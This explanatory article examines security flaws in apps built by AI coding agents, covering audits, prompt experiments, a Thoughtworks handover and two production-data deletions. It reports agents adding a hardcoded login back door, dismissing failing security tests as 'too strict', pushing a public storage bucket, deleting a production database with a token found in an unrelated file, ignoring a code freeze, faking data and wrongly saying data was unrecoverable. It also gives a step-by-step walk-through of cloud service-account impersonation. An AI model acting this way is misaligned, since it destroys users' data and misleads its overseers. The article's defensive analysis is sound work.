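The code finds the account for an email address and logs the visitor in. It ignores the password because the users table had no password column yet. Anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in to that customer's account. This is a clear example of self-admitted technical debt, and a search for "TODO" before release would have found it.

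The app fuyou kept OAuth tokens, which let an app act for a user on another service, in the visitor's browser. It first passed them through a function named `encrypt`:

```js
encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text)  // Base64, for demo
}
```

`btoa` is a standard browser function that encodes text in Base64, which uses no key. It turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=", and `atob` turns it back, so any script running on the page could recover the tokens in one step. This shortcut is harder to find than a TODO because the comment does not mark the work as unfinished and the function's name suggests that the tokens are safe.

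In a project called IPC, the Supabase login service was failing. The agent added another way to log in:

```js
// Hardcoded check since Supabase Auth is broken
if (email == '<one address>' && password == '<one password>') {
  return NextResponse.json({ success: true })
}
```

The error went away, and anyone who read the code on GitHub could then log in too. Moving the hardcoded password to a separate store would leave the back door in place. The fix is to delete this code and find out why the real login fails.

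### How much of this began in a prototype

Four of the causes are consistent with an experiment reaching real users with its shortcuts still in place. Forgotten obligations (50), demo-oriented design (174), function-fix side effects (100) and steps left to the user (72) together account for 396 flaws, or 33.4% of the total.

That count is probably generous. An agent could add IPC's back door to a ten-year-old product as easily as to a prototype. Steps left to the user can also go wrong at any release. In one project, an agent wrote a backup routine assuming the user would keep the backup files out of GitHub, but the user uploaded them, and they contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. A narrower count would include only forgotten obligations and demo-oriented design, where someone intended the weak code to be temporary or for show. Those two causes account for 224 flaws,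 or 18.9%.

Unstated security rules account for 658 flaws (55.5%), which can be explained without a prototype stage. In a project called Vecto-Pilot, the code took a reply from another service and wrote it straight into a web page. Anyone who could slip a script into that reply could run it in a visitor's browser. The code lacked escaping, a routine step that makes the browser display the reply as text instead of running it. Leaving escaping out saves almost no time, and the page looks the same either way. Most likely, nobody asked for it or noticed it was missing.

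Some of the 658 may still be shortcuts that left no trace, because the researchers could judge only from what remained in each project, which seldom includes the user's conversation with the agent. Moltbook's open tables, whose origin is just as unclear, would probably be classed with the 658.

The share also depends on the sample. The earlier version of the paper, which drew its 200 apps from a larger collection, attributed 620 of 1,471 flaws (42%) to the same four causes. About a third is the better estimate because it comes from the revised audit, but the nine-point difference suggests that it is still rough.

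### Building the features again

For the replay experiment, Deng and colleagues chose 70 flaws and returned each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature and checked whether the flaw came back. In the baseline, Claude Code ran with its normal settings and a request in a layperson's words. Seven other configurations each changed one thing, such as the wording of the request, the model or the security instructions that the agent loaded. They tested each flaw three times in each configuration, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per configuration.

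| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| The request asks for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| The agent loads a security skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| The request asks the agent to check its own work | 50 | 23.8% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, and so did the security skill. Their results differ by only two runs, so neither is clearly better.

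Detailed technical instructions made the agent's code much less secure. The paper's earlier version had reported the same effect in a smaller trial. The researchers concluded that the agent had followed the specification more literally and used less security judgement of its own. If they are right, a developer who describes a feature precisely but forgets to mention who may use it can get less secure code than a novice who asks for the feature in one sentence.

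The self-check results are a reason to be cautious about small experiments. In the earlier trial, which replayed only 15 flaws, asking the agent to review its changes lowered the flaw rate from 40% to 18%, making it one of the best measures. With 70 flaws, the improvement was only four runs in 210. The earlier trial also suggested that a larger model avoids more flaws caused by missing knowledge but takes demo-style shortcuts more often. That finding calls for the same caution because it rests on 15 runs per group.

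The security skill did not reduce forgotten obligations, possibly because its rules are general, while a postponed task is specific to one project. One project in the smaller trial already had a function for encrypting credentials, but nothing used it. In 17 of 24 runs, the agent saved an access token for the online shop service Shopify as plain text. It avoided this in all three runs where it was told to write production-ready code. One flaw can't establish a pattern, and even the full experiment averaged only nine or ten flaws per cause, so its overall percentages are more reliable than its results for any single cause.

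The effect of the production-ready request suggests that part of the problem is missing information, since an agent that knows its code will face real users tends to write it differently. But in the experiment the agent had this information before it wrote the feature, whereas other people came to rely on the renewals page only later. The replay did not test whether an agent can repair a finished prototype once it is told that the prototype now has users.

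### Security prompts in other experiments

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, also found that a short reminder helps. They took 150 scenarios based on flaws in real software, removed the code around each flaw, and had agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Each scenario came in three sizes, from a single function to a large part of the project, for 450 tasks in total. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. The best of six models, Claude Fable 5, passed both kinds of test on 25.1% of the tasks. Agents would probably do better on ordinary code, because the researchers favoured difficult cases.

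They then repeated the tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The share of working code hardly changed for the three models that improved most, so their gains did not come from breaking features.

Even with the reminder, every model failed more than half of the tasks. The hardest flaws were the ones that depend on a policy, such as which data a reply may reveal. Without the reminder, the six models together passed 34.3% of the tasks about memory safety, where the missing protection is usually a simple check inside the code at hand, but only 0.7% of the tasks about exposed information. This fits the audit, where a large group of flaws involved unstated rules. Whether a stranger may read a customer's record depends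 on what the app is for, and an agent has to guess if nobody tells it.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer instruction on apps that agents built from scratch. Claude Code and OpenAI's agent, Codex, each built 100 small web apps twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph requiring specific security measures, including strong password storage, checks on who owns a record, and no secrets in the code. Scanners reported 35% fewer problems per app when the paragraph was included, with similar reductions for both agents. High-severity reports about the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54.

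These are unconfirmed scanner reports. Most of the reduction came from issues like security headers, cookie settings and default settings that reveal too much information, many of which would have been dismissed in the audit of the 200 apps. The fall in high-severity reports is more relevant to the flaws in that audit, but Andročec did not check whether an attacker could exploit any of the high-severity issues.

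Apps built with the paragraph in the prompt also used about twice as many packages of outside code, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages had no purpose. Twenty of the specifications described JavaScript apps with no users or accounts, yet with the paragraph the agents added a login or session package in 36 of 38 comparable cases, compared with 17 without it. They apparently treated the requirements as features to build. The number of warnings per package did not rise, and three packages accounted for all the warnings from newly added ones. Twelve apps used only alternatives to those three and had no such warnings. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might therefore prevent most of the added warnings, but nobody has tested this.

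Andročec's paragraph was detailed and technical, which seems to conflict with the 45.7% in the replay experiment. The results probably differ because Andročec listed protections, while the technical requests in the replay described the feature.

Security prompts helped less in an older experiment. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gave agents 186 requests for new features in existing open-source projects. Asking the agent to identify the likely risks first, or telling it the exact type of flaw to avoid, produced only slightly more secure solutions and fewer working ones. Andročec suggests that security prompts help mainly when an agent starts from scratch and can choose the defaults. The newer results count against this explanation, because the agents in the replay and in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues also worked inside existing projects. Newer models may respond better to a reminder, though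 DeepSeek's result shows that some still do not.

### Noticing a risk and leaving it there

The flaw came back in 434 of the replay runs. In 90 of them (21%), the agent noted the risk but still produced the insecure code. In the smaller trial, agents often wrote a warning or recommendation in a comment instead of making the change, which is little help to someone who doesn't read the code.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this gap more directly in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at places with known memory flaws. Whenever one of three agents reproduced the flaw, the researchers asked it to review what it had just written. On average, the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of these cases, but they had seldom mentioned it when they delivered the code. Of the five models checked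 for such warnings, the best gave one in 11.8% of cases, and three never did.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, calls this a "knowledge–actuation gap": models usually have the relevant security knowledge but often fail to turn it into secure, working code. *SecureVibe* (2026), which compared secure and insecure attempts at the same kind of task, found that some insecure attempts included general security work but missed the actual flaw. Wu and colleagues report that when the model Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as "too strict" and left the code unchanged.

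The self-check did little in the replay, even though agents can name most of their flaws when asked. Timing may be one reason, because Sun and colleagues asked a separate question after the agent had finished, whereas the self-check was an extra line in the original request. The flaws were also different. An agent can find a missing memory check by reading the code, but to recognise that a page should not be public, it has to know who was supposed to see it. Naming a flaw also does not fix it, and Sun and colleagues did not ask the agents to repair what they had found.

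A separate AI reviewer also misses many flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's security review tool found 126 of 265 flaws in proposed changes (47.5%). Together, all the agents in the study found 242 (91.3%), so different reviewers evidently catch different flaws. However, a support manager with a finished page is unlikely to use even one reviewer.

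### Insecure code as an example to follow

A prototype's shortcuts can also spread into code that an agent writes later. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same C or C++ task in two copies of a project, one where similar existing code was secure and one where it was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of runs when the existing code was secure and in 42.0% when it was not. Across five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points. When asked to explain the faulty code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

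The effect was much smaller in web apps. Agents built a new app next to finished ones that it did not depend on, and flaws in the finished apps lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average. The effect was probably larger in the C and C++ tasks because agents relied on the surrounding code.

The wording of the request also affected how strongly existing code influenced the agents. Telling them to follow the existing structure and style strengthened the influence of both good and bad examples. For GLM-5.3, this instruction doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. A general security reminder weakened the influence but did not remove it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run of the C and C++ tasks when the existing code was secure, but in only 68.0% of runs when it was insecure.

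Sun and colleagues created the insecure copies on purpose and did not study prototypes, but the same thing could easily happen to the renewals page. An agent that adds a second page will find that the first has no login and that the configuration file contains an administrator's key. An engineer who takes over the tool and asks an agent to extend it "in the same style" could end up with both shortcuts in the new code.

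## A marketing prototype handed to engineers at Thoughtworks

When a prototype passes to another team, people who did not build it can review it before more people use it. At Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, someone in global marketing who was not an engineer used Google's Gemini, Replit and Claude to build a tool that assembles videos in the company's style. The tool was meant for the company's 10,000 employees, and the marketing department's own AI engineers took on scaling it up.

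*The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) gives the engineers' account of what followed. Twice, an AI tool proposed a setting that would have allowed far too much access, and both times someone on the team questioned it.

### Two near misses

The agent first proposed making a storage bucket (a named container for files in the cloud) public, or setting its files to "anyone with the link". When the team objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. A public bucket could have exposed unreleased brand material and audience data. Identity photos of Tea's users leaked through a storage area that was open in the same way.

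In the second case, a service account had received the "Access Token Creator" role, so it could have created short-lived tokens and reached databases and other resources that the task did not require. The team noticed this before running the code.

It is unclear whether these faults came with the prototype. Koul and colleagues introduce them as cracks they discovered when asked to scale a vibe-coded tool, which suggests that the marketer's version already had them. But they also describe an agent recommending the public bucket and the team arguing with it, which suggests that the engineers were using AI themselves and ran into both problems during their own work. In that case, the same advice could have come up in any project. Either way, the handover brought in people who knew that "every company does it" was a bad answer, which the marketer might not have known.

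### How one service account can act as another

The second near miss is harder to recognise than a public bucket, because the role's name gives little idea of what it allows. The team presumably meant the role Google Cloud calls Service Account Token Creator.

A service account can receive access to things such as a folder of videos. The role gives other accounts access to the service account itself. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that whoever holds the role on a service account can create access tokens for that account and sign data in its name. An access token is a temporary credential that lets anyone who has it reach whatever the service account can reach. Google Cloud's *Service account impersonation* compares this to a similar feature at Amazon.

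Suppose the video tool runs under an account named `video-app`. It belongs to a cloud project, a group of related resources and accounts, that also contains `audience-reports`, an account that reads a database of marketing contacts. Someone has given `video-app` the Token Creator role on the whole project. An attacker who finds a way to run code on the tool's server could then do the following:

1. The attacker's code asks the metadata server, a local service that supplies credentials, for a token for `video-app`. By default, any code on the machine can do this.
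2. The code presents that token to Google's credentials service and requests a token for `audience-reports`.
3. Google checks whether `video-app` may create tokens for that account. The role covers every service account in the project, so Google issues the token.
4. The attacker reads the contact database, which `video-app` has no permission of its own to open.
5. If `audience-reports` holds the role on an account in another project, the attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 there.

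Google Cloud calls this movement between projects "lateral movement." Developers sometimes build such chains on purpose. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* explains how to set up a chain in which the first account holds the role on the second, and the second holds it on the third.

The tokens last a few hours at most, but this is little protection while the attacker controls the tool, since the code can keep requesting new ones. Most audit logs name both the impersonating account and the impersonated one, but an organisation has to turn on extra logging to record every impersonation.

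`video-app` may expose more than the contact database. Some Google Cloud services create a default service account that, depending on the organisation's settings, automatically gets the Editor role and can read and change everything in the project. If `video-app` can impersonate every account in such a project, it can also read and change everything there. An agent with such a broad credential could also do serious damage without an attacker, as in the two deletions of production data covered in the next section.

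Koul and colleagues do not say whether the role applied to one account or to a whole project. They warn that an attacker could have moved through "an entire cloud workspace", which fits a project-wide grant better.

### A narrower grant

The role has legitimate uses. Google recommends it for a "token broker", a part of an application that gives the other parts temporary tokens with only the access each one needs. The role also lets an account sign temporary links to private files, a common alternative to a public bucket. That may be why the agent proposed the role for a video tool, although the team gives no reason.

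The danger depends largely on what the role applies to. Google Cloud's *Manage access to service accounts* shows how to grant it on a single account. For the video tool, the command could look like this:

```
gcloud iam service-accounts add-iam-policy-binding \
  video-files@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com \
  --member=serviceAccount:video-app@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com \
  --role=roles/iam.serviceAccountTokenCreator
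```

The first address is the account that the tool may impersonate, and the second is the tool's own account. The command does not give the tool access to `audience-reports`. The command for a project-wide grant is about the same length and begins `gcloud projects add-iam-policy-binding example-project`. A project-wide grant also saves work later, because the tool can use any account it later needs. The administrator's key on the renewals page was convenient for the same reason.

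| Token Creator role for `video-app` | What an attacker who controls the tool can reach |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever `video-app` can reach |
| On `video-app` itself | The same, but the tool can also sign temporary links to its files |
| On `video-files` | Also whatever `video-files` can reach |
| On the whole project | Also whatever any service account in the project can reach |

Granting the role on one account is safe only if that account is restricted. If `video-files` holds the role on other accounts, a tool that can use `video-files` can reach those accounts too. Many tools don't need the role at all, because a developer can attach a service account to a server, and code running there gets that account's credentials directly.

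A scanner can look for grants that are too wide. The monitoring company Datadog publishes a rule against giving users this role on a whole project, and notes that such a grant also covers service accounts created later. The rule is written for users, but the role at Thoughtworks went to a service account, so a team relying on a similar rule should make sure its scanner also checks grants made to service accounts.

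### Instructions and blocking checks

The team discussed the near misses with engineering and security colleagues and concluded that telling an agent to be safe is different from enforcing safety. An agent can misunderstand or ignore an instruction, and may drop it when a user pushes back or rephrases the request. Koul and colleagues contrast asking an agent to write tests first, which they call a "suggestion", with setting up a build tool that rejects code with too few tests, which they call a "gate".

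At Thoughtworks, the agent's advice became safer after pushback because the people pushing back were engineers who wanted private storage. An agent that gives way to engineers might give way just as easily to a marketer who has a deadline and wants the link to work.

The team borrows its vocabulary from Birgitta Böckeler, a Thoughtworks engineer who describes in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* how developers can surround an agent with controls. Guides steer the agent before it acts, and sensors inspect what it has produced. Either kind can be computational, meaning that an ordinary program applies a fixed rule, or inferential, meaning that it depends on an AI model's judgement. Applied to the public bucket, the four combinations might look like this:

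| | Guide | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | A project template that creates private storage | A script that stops the release if a bucket is public |
| Inferential | A written rule telling the agent never to make storage public | A second AI model that reviews the change |

A sensor blocks a release only if the release depends on its result. If nobody has to act on a scanner's report, the code can be released even when the scanner finds a problem.

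Koul and colleagues also want the agent to keep correcting its code until the scanner passes it. This could save reviewers a lot of work, but it gives the agent a reason to weaken the check instead of fixing the fault. Some agents in the audit of 200 live apps cleared errors in much the same way. The agent should therefore not have permission to edit or disable the check.

Both near misses involved cloud settings, which a person or agent can often change with a single command, without releasing any code. A rule in the cloud account would still apply to such a change, even though a check in the release process would miss it. Google Cloud, for example, lets an organisation forbid the creation of service account keys throughout a project and stop default accounts from automatically receiving the Editor role. The second rule does not remove the role from accounts that already have it, so someone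 still has to check older accounts.

To address these problems, the team instructs the agent mainly through a security context file that loads at the start of every coding session. In it, the team tells the agent to give each account the least access it needs, keep secrets out of code and use only well-established packages. The team reviews the file and keeps it under version control. Before deployment, code must also pass static analysis, a scan for secrets and a check of its cloud settings, and another person must review what the agent wrote.

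Koul and colleagues write that the file's rules "force" an agent to refuse unsafe requests, but then add that the checks must catch the problem if the agent fails to follow the rules. The second description is more accurate, because security prompts reduced the number of flaws in the experiments described earlier but did not eliminate them.

The most useful proposal for builders who are not engineers is probably a set of templates with a login, private storage and secret handling already in place, because the marketer would not have to know what to ask for. Supabase's new default for database tables helps in the same way.

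The team also advises builders to question every permission an agent suggests, and to ask the agent to play an attacker and test its own work. Koul and colleagues report that the second technique "consistently" finds vulnerabilities, but they give no figures. A daily digest of newly published vulnerabilities helps with outdated packages, but it would not have caught either near miss, because both came from how someone configured a working service.

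The team rolled the tool out to 150 users, 1.5% of the intended audience, at one marketing hackathon. Koul and colleagues call it secure and production-ready, but they do not mention any outside test or say how many faults the automatic checks stopped. The case is good evidence that a knowledgeable reviewer can catch a dangerous setting, but much weaker evidence that the remedies that followed worked.

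### Hardening the prototype or starting again

Koul and colleagues don't say how much of the marketer's code survived. A team in their position can harden the prototype, which means keeping the code and fixing its shortcuts one by one, or keep only the idea and rewrite the software. Hardening used to be the obvious choice for anything large because a rewrite could take years.

Agents have made rewriting much cheaper. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used 64 copies of Claude in parallel to translate Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the Zig programming language to Rust. The agents converted 535,496 lines in about two days, and fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's estimate that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's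 normal prices. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses a connection to Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025.

Bun's agents had a mature program to copy, and they succeeded if the new version behaved like the old one. A prototype needs a different kind of rewrite, because a faithful translation of the renewals page into Rust would still have no login. To remove the shortcuts, someone has to decide what the page should do and who may use it, then have the agent build from that description. Keeping the old code away from the agent is also safer, because the agents that Sun and colleagues tested readily followed insecure examples.

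One developer threw away a prototype for a different reason. *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026) is a first-hand account of building developer tools for SQLite, a widely used database. The developer, who works on the performance analysis tool Perfetto, spent most of January vibe coding with Claude Code, delegating nearly all the design and programming to it. The prototype worked, but when the developer reviewed the code in late January, it was "complete spaghetti", with functions scattered across files and large parts the developer did not understand.

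The developer started again, mostly in Rust, and this time made the design decisions, reviewed every change and set up automatic checks. The first public version came out in mid-March. The prototype was still useful because it proved that the approach could work and left more than 500 tests, many of which seemed reusable. But those tests had also made the prototype seem sounder than it was. Several times during the vibe-coding phase, one new test case showed that the design of a whole component was wrong.

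This is close to Brooks's original advice to throw the first version away. His later objection about the effort involved is weaker when that version takes one person a month of spare time. The developer still calls January a lost month and suspects that thinking the architecture through without AI might have been faster.

At the software company Intercom, switching to a new tool forced a rebuild. Intercom's *Notes from a product design vibe coding hackathon* recounts how three product designers used Lovable at a hackathon in May 2025 to make a website for the company's design team. After four hours they had a messy version. Lovable had reported that visitors could scroll the page and drag its contents, but neither feature worked. Their colleagues voted it the best project, so they had to launch it.

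The designers moved to another coding tool, Cursor, but found no way to bring the Lovable version with them, so they rebuilt the site from scratch. They refined it over two weeks and put it online with almost no help from engineers. This went well, but there was little for a stranger to steal, because the site presents articles, videos and podcasts that Intercom wants the public to see. The same process would be much riskier for the renewals page.

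Hardening can also go wrong when an agent does the repairs. In one prototype built by Waseem and colleagues, the analysis results did not display properly. Each time the agent was asked for a fix, it added hundreds of lines without solving the problem, until someone read the code and found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program. In another system, an agent regenerated one service and changed how it handled logins, so the services that depended on it began rejecting requests. Waseem and colleagues recommend treating generated code as a first draft that must pass automatic checks before anyone merges it.

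Brocoders (2026), an agency that repairs AI-built apps, decides whether to keep, fix or rebuild each module of an app. In one app written mostly by agents, it found 125 issues, eight of them critical. It estimated that fixing them in place would take about 960 developer hours, or roughly six months for one person, and rebuilt the app instead. The agency earns money from this kind of work, so its estimate is not neutral.

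Rebuilding a prototype removes most of its shortcuts, but does much less to add missing protections that nobody specified. The agent that rebuilds it may leave them out too, as the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues showed, so the rebuilt version needs the same release checks as a hardened prototype.

For a small tool, the choice between repairing and rebuilding should probably depend more on whether the receiving engineers can follow the code than on how many faults it has. Engineers who can follow it may be able to find and fix each shortcut, and repairing the code keeps any useful behaviour that nobody has written down. If they can't follow it, they have no good way of knowing when they have found the last shortcut. The renewals page is simple enough to describe in a few lines, so engineers could easily rebuild it, provided that the support manager explains what she uses it for.

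Neither choice removes the prototype's cloud resources or permissions. If Thoughtworks had deployed the video tool with a public bucket and a powerful service account and later deleted the code, the bucket would still be public and the account would still have its role. Google recommends giving each application its own service account, so that a team can disable the account when it retires the application. If several tools share an account, the team may not know what else will stop working if it disables that account. Google also advises disabling an account for a while before deleting it, because a new account with the same name does not inherit the old permissions.

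## Two deletions of production data by agents with too much access

The engineers at Thoughtworks noticed the overpowered service account before it did any harm. In two other cases, people learned how much access an agent had only after it deleted production data. In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, an established software business, using a token that its founder, Jer Crane, had created for another purpose. In July 2025 Replit's agent erased the business contacts in an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building as an experiment.

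Only Lemkin's app was clearly an experiment that held real data. Some PocketOS customers had subscribed for five years, and nothing suggests that the PocketOS token was left over from a prototype. But in both cases, the agent had more access than its task required.

### A token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's page *Cursor* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

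The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task.

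Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) for the company's services. The agent sent it to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to manage a Railway account, with this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "...") }
```

A "mutation" is a request that changes something. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

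When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* covers this reply under the heading "Confessing without understanding". That caution is sensible because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. Neither Crane nor Railway explains why production data was on a volume that the agent apparently took for a staging volume.

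They also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each one is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. A Railway employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds:

| Railway token | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account, in every workspace |
| Workspace | One workspace |
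| Project | One project, or a single environment within it |

PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

A narrower token might not have helped, however. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works but not on what it can do there. The custom domains probably belonged to the live service, so a token for managing them would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume there. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

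### What PocketOS lost and recovered

Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

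The missing data was recoverable. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up its own. Tom's Hardware reproduces a 27 April post by Crane announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the company got all of it back.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS's customers went without their records for most of a weekend.

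Users who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API had no such delay. Railway's staff knew this. On 13 April a customer wrote in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that they had mistakenly deleted the volume with their production data. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and did not mention an agent, so this was probably a human mistake.

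After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. The delay protects volumes but not the tables inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a database command deleted a whole group of tables. One reply said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

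### An experiment with real contacts

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription software businesses. He spent nine days instructing Replit's agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the records.

Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's tally of the loss, which was records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr repeats these numbers, but they may not be exact. NDTV reports that Lemkin had also complained about the agent covering up faults with fake data and reports.

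Lemkin had told the agent to observe a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so these were only chat messages. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. That explanation is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession.

The agent could delete the live records because development had no separate database. In an announcement reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data. According to a summary of a post by Replit's Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, sharing one database had made changes simpler. SaaStr writes that it never imagined the development and live databases would be the same.

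The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery.

Lemkin's app was an experiment, but it held real business records, so it was in production even if nobody outside his team used it. It's unclear from the accounts whether anyone did. The Stack calls the app a "pet project" and considers "production" a grand word for it.

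### What separate databases protect

On 20 July 2025 Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company had begun separating development and production databases. This separation was still in beta when Digital Watch published *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

According to Replit's current documentation, the builder and the agent work on a development database, and the published app uses a production database. The agent can usually read a copy of the production data but can't change the original. When the builder publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes to the production database's structure, such as new columns, but it flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If someone removes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it within seven days.

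The approval step still depends on a builder who may not understand the question. For instance, if the agent renames a column, Replit asks the builder whether the change is a rename and drops the column's data unless the builder confirms that it is.

A larger gap is that Replit creates the production database only when the builder publishes the app. Until then, any real records are in the development database, which the agent can edit. If the support manager had built the renewals page on Replit and used it from the editor without publishing it, separating the databases would not have protected her 4,000 customer records. SaaStr believes the new system would have saved Lemkin's records, but that depends on whether he had published the app and which database held the records.

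Older apps did not get the protection immediately. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user wrote that Replit had labelled a database "Development Database" although it held live customer data, and that they could find no production database. Another user replied that Replit was still working on moving existing apps to the new arrangement.

Copied apps had a similar problem. Under Replit's older system, anyone who forked an app, or copied it to make their own version, also copied the address of its database. Both apps then used the same data, so someone who forked an app just to try an idea could change the original's live records. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

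### Which change would have prevented each loss

Each deletion depended on several conditions:

| Condition | PocketOS | Lemkin's app |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A token that Crane had created | Database access that Replit gave the agent |
| Access beyond the task | The whole Railway account | Permission to delete live records |
| How the agent got it | It found the token in a file | It had access from the start |
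| Separate environment | Yes, but the token also worked in production | No |
| Confirmation before deletion | None | None, only instructions in the chat |
| Backups | Lost with the volume, except for offsite copies | Available through rollback |

If the token at PocketOS had only been able to manage domains, the deletion would have failed with an error. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would also have prevented the deletion, unless the agent found another one. An ordinary confirmation box is weaker protection because an agent can type a volume's name as easily as a person can. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message or email.

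The 48-hour delay is probably the best single change for a service like Railway. The outage would still have happened, but Crane could have reversed the deletion as soon as he noticed it. The delay works whichever token someone uses, and it would have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April. Offsite backups eventually saved PocketOS's data, but Crane spent the weekend not knowing whether he could get it back.

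Lemkin's app would have benefited most from keeping real records in a separate database from the day he first added them. An enforced freeze would also have stopped this deletion, but would have protected the records only while it lasted. Railway's delay would not have helped, because Replit's agent deleted records inside the database without deleting the database's storage.

### Agent, platform or operator

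Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He was using a leading model and had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the version control program. That rule arguably did not cover deleting a volume, but another prohibited guessing. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that case.

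Cursor's side of the story is missing. Leib asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no answer from either company.

Abdelwahab puts more of the blame on the agent, which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He writes that Railway's API did what it had always done for a valid request. He recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the fixed tools only limit what an agent can do through the server. An agent that can run commands and finds a powerful token in a file can still call the API directly, as the one at PocketOS did.

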